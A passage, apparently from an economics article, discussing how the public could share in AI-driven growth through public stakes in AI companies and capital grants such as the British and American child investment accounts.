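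A public stake without control would be worth much less if the company produced mainly for its founder. If the founder used the robots to build more robots and palaces for himself, the public could own 30 percent of the company and receive nothing. To benefit reliably, the public would need voting shares or a legal right to part of the output. Trammell and Patel mention a broader proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into one or a few publicly traded companies, which governments would regulate like utilities. Small investors could then own part of the technology, though the merger would also remove competitors.

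Capital grants would give people shares of their own. Britain set up long-term savings accounts for children born between late 2002 and early 2011, and paid £250 or more into most of them. A new government stopped paying for later children, but those who already had accounts kept them. Under a 2025 law, the United States now puts $1,000 into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028.

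In 18 years, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 at a 5 percent annual return and to almost $1.5 million at 50 percent. Even a small grant could therefore prevent poverty if it came before a period of very fast growth, though its owner's share of the economy would stay tiny. The American accounts hold funds of publicly traded shares, so children would miss the growth of companies that stayed private. They could also spend everything as adults, with no wages to rebuild their savings. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people can draw down such assets, as pension rules already do for workers before they retire.
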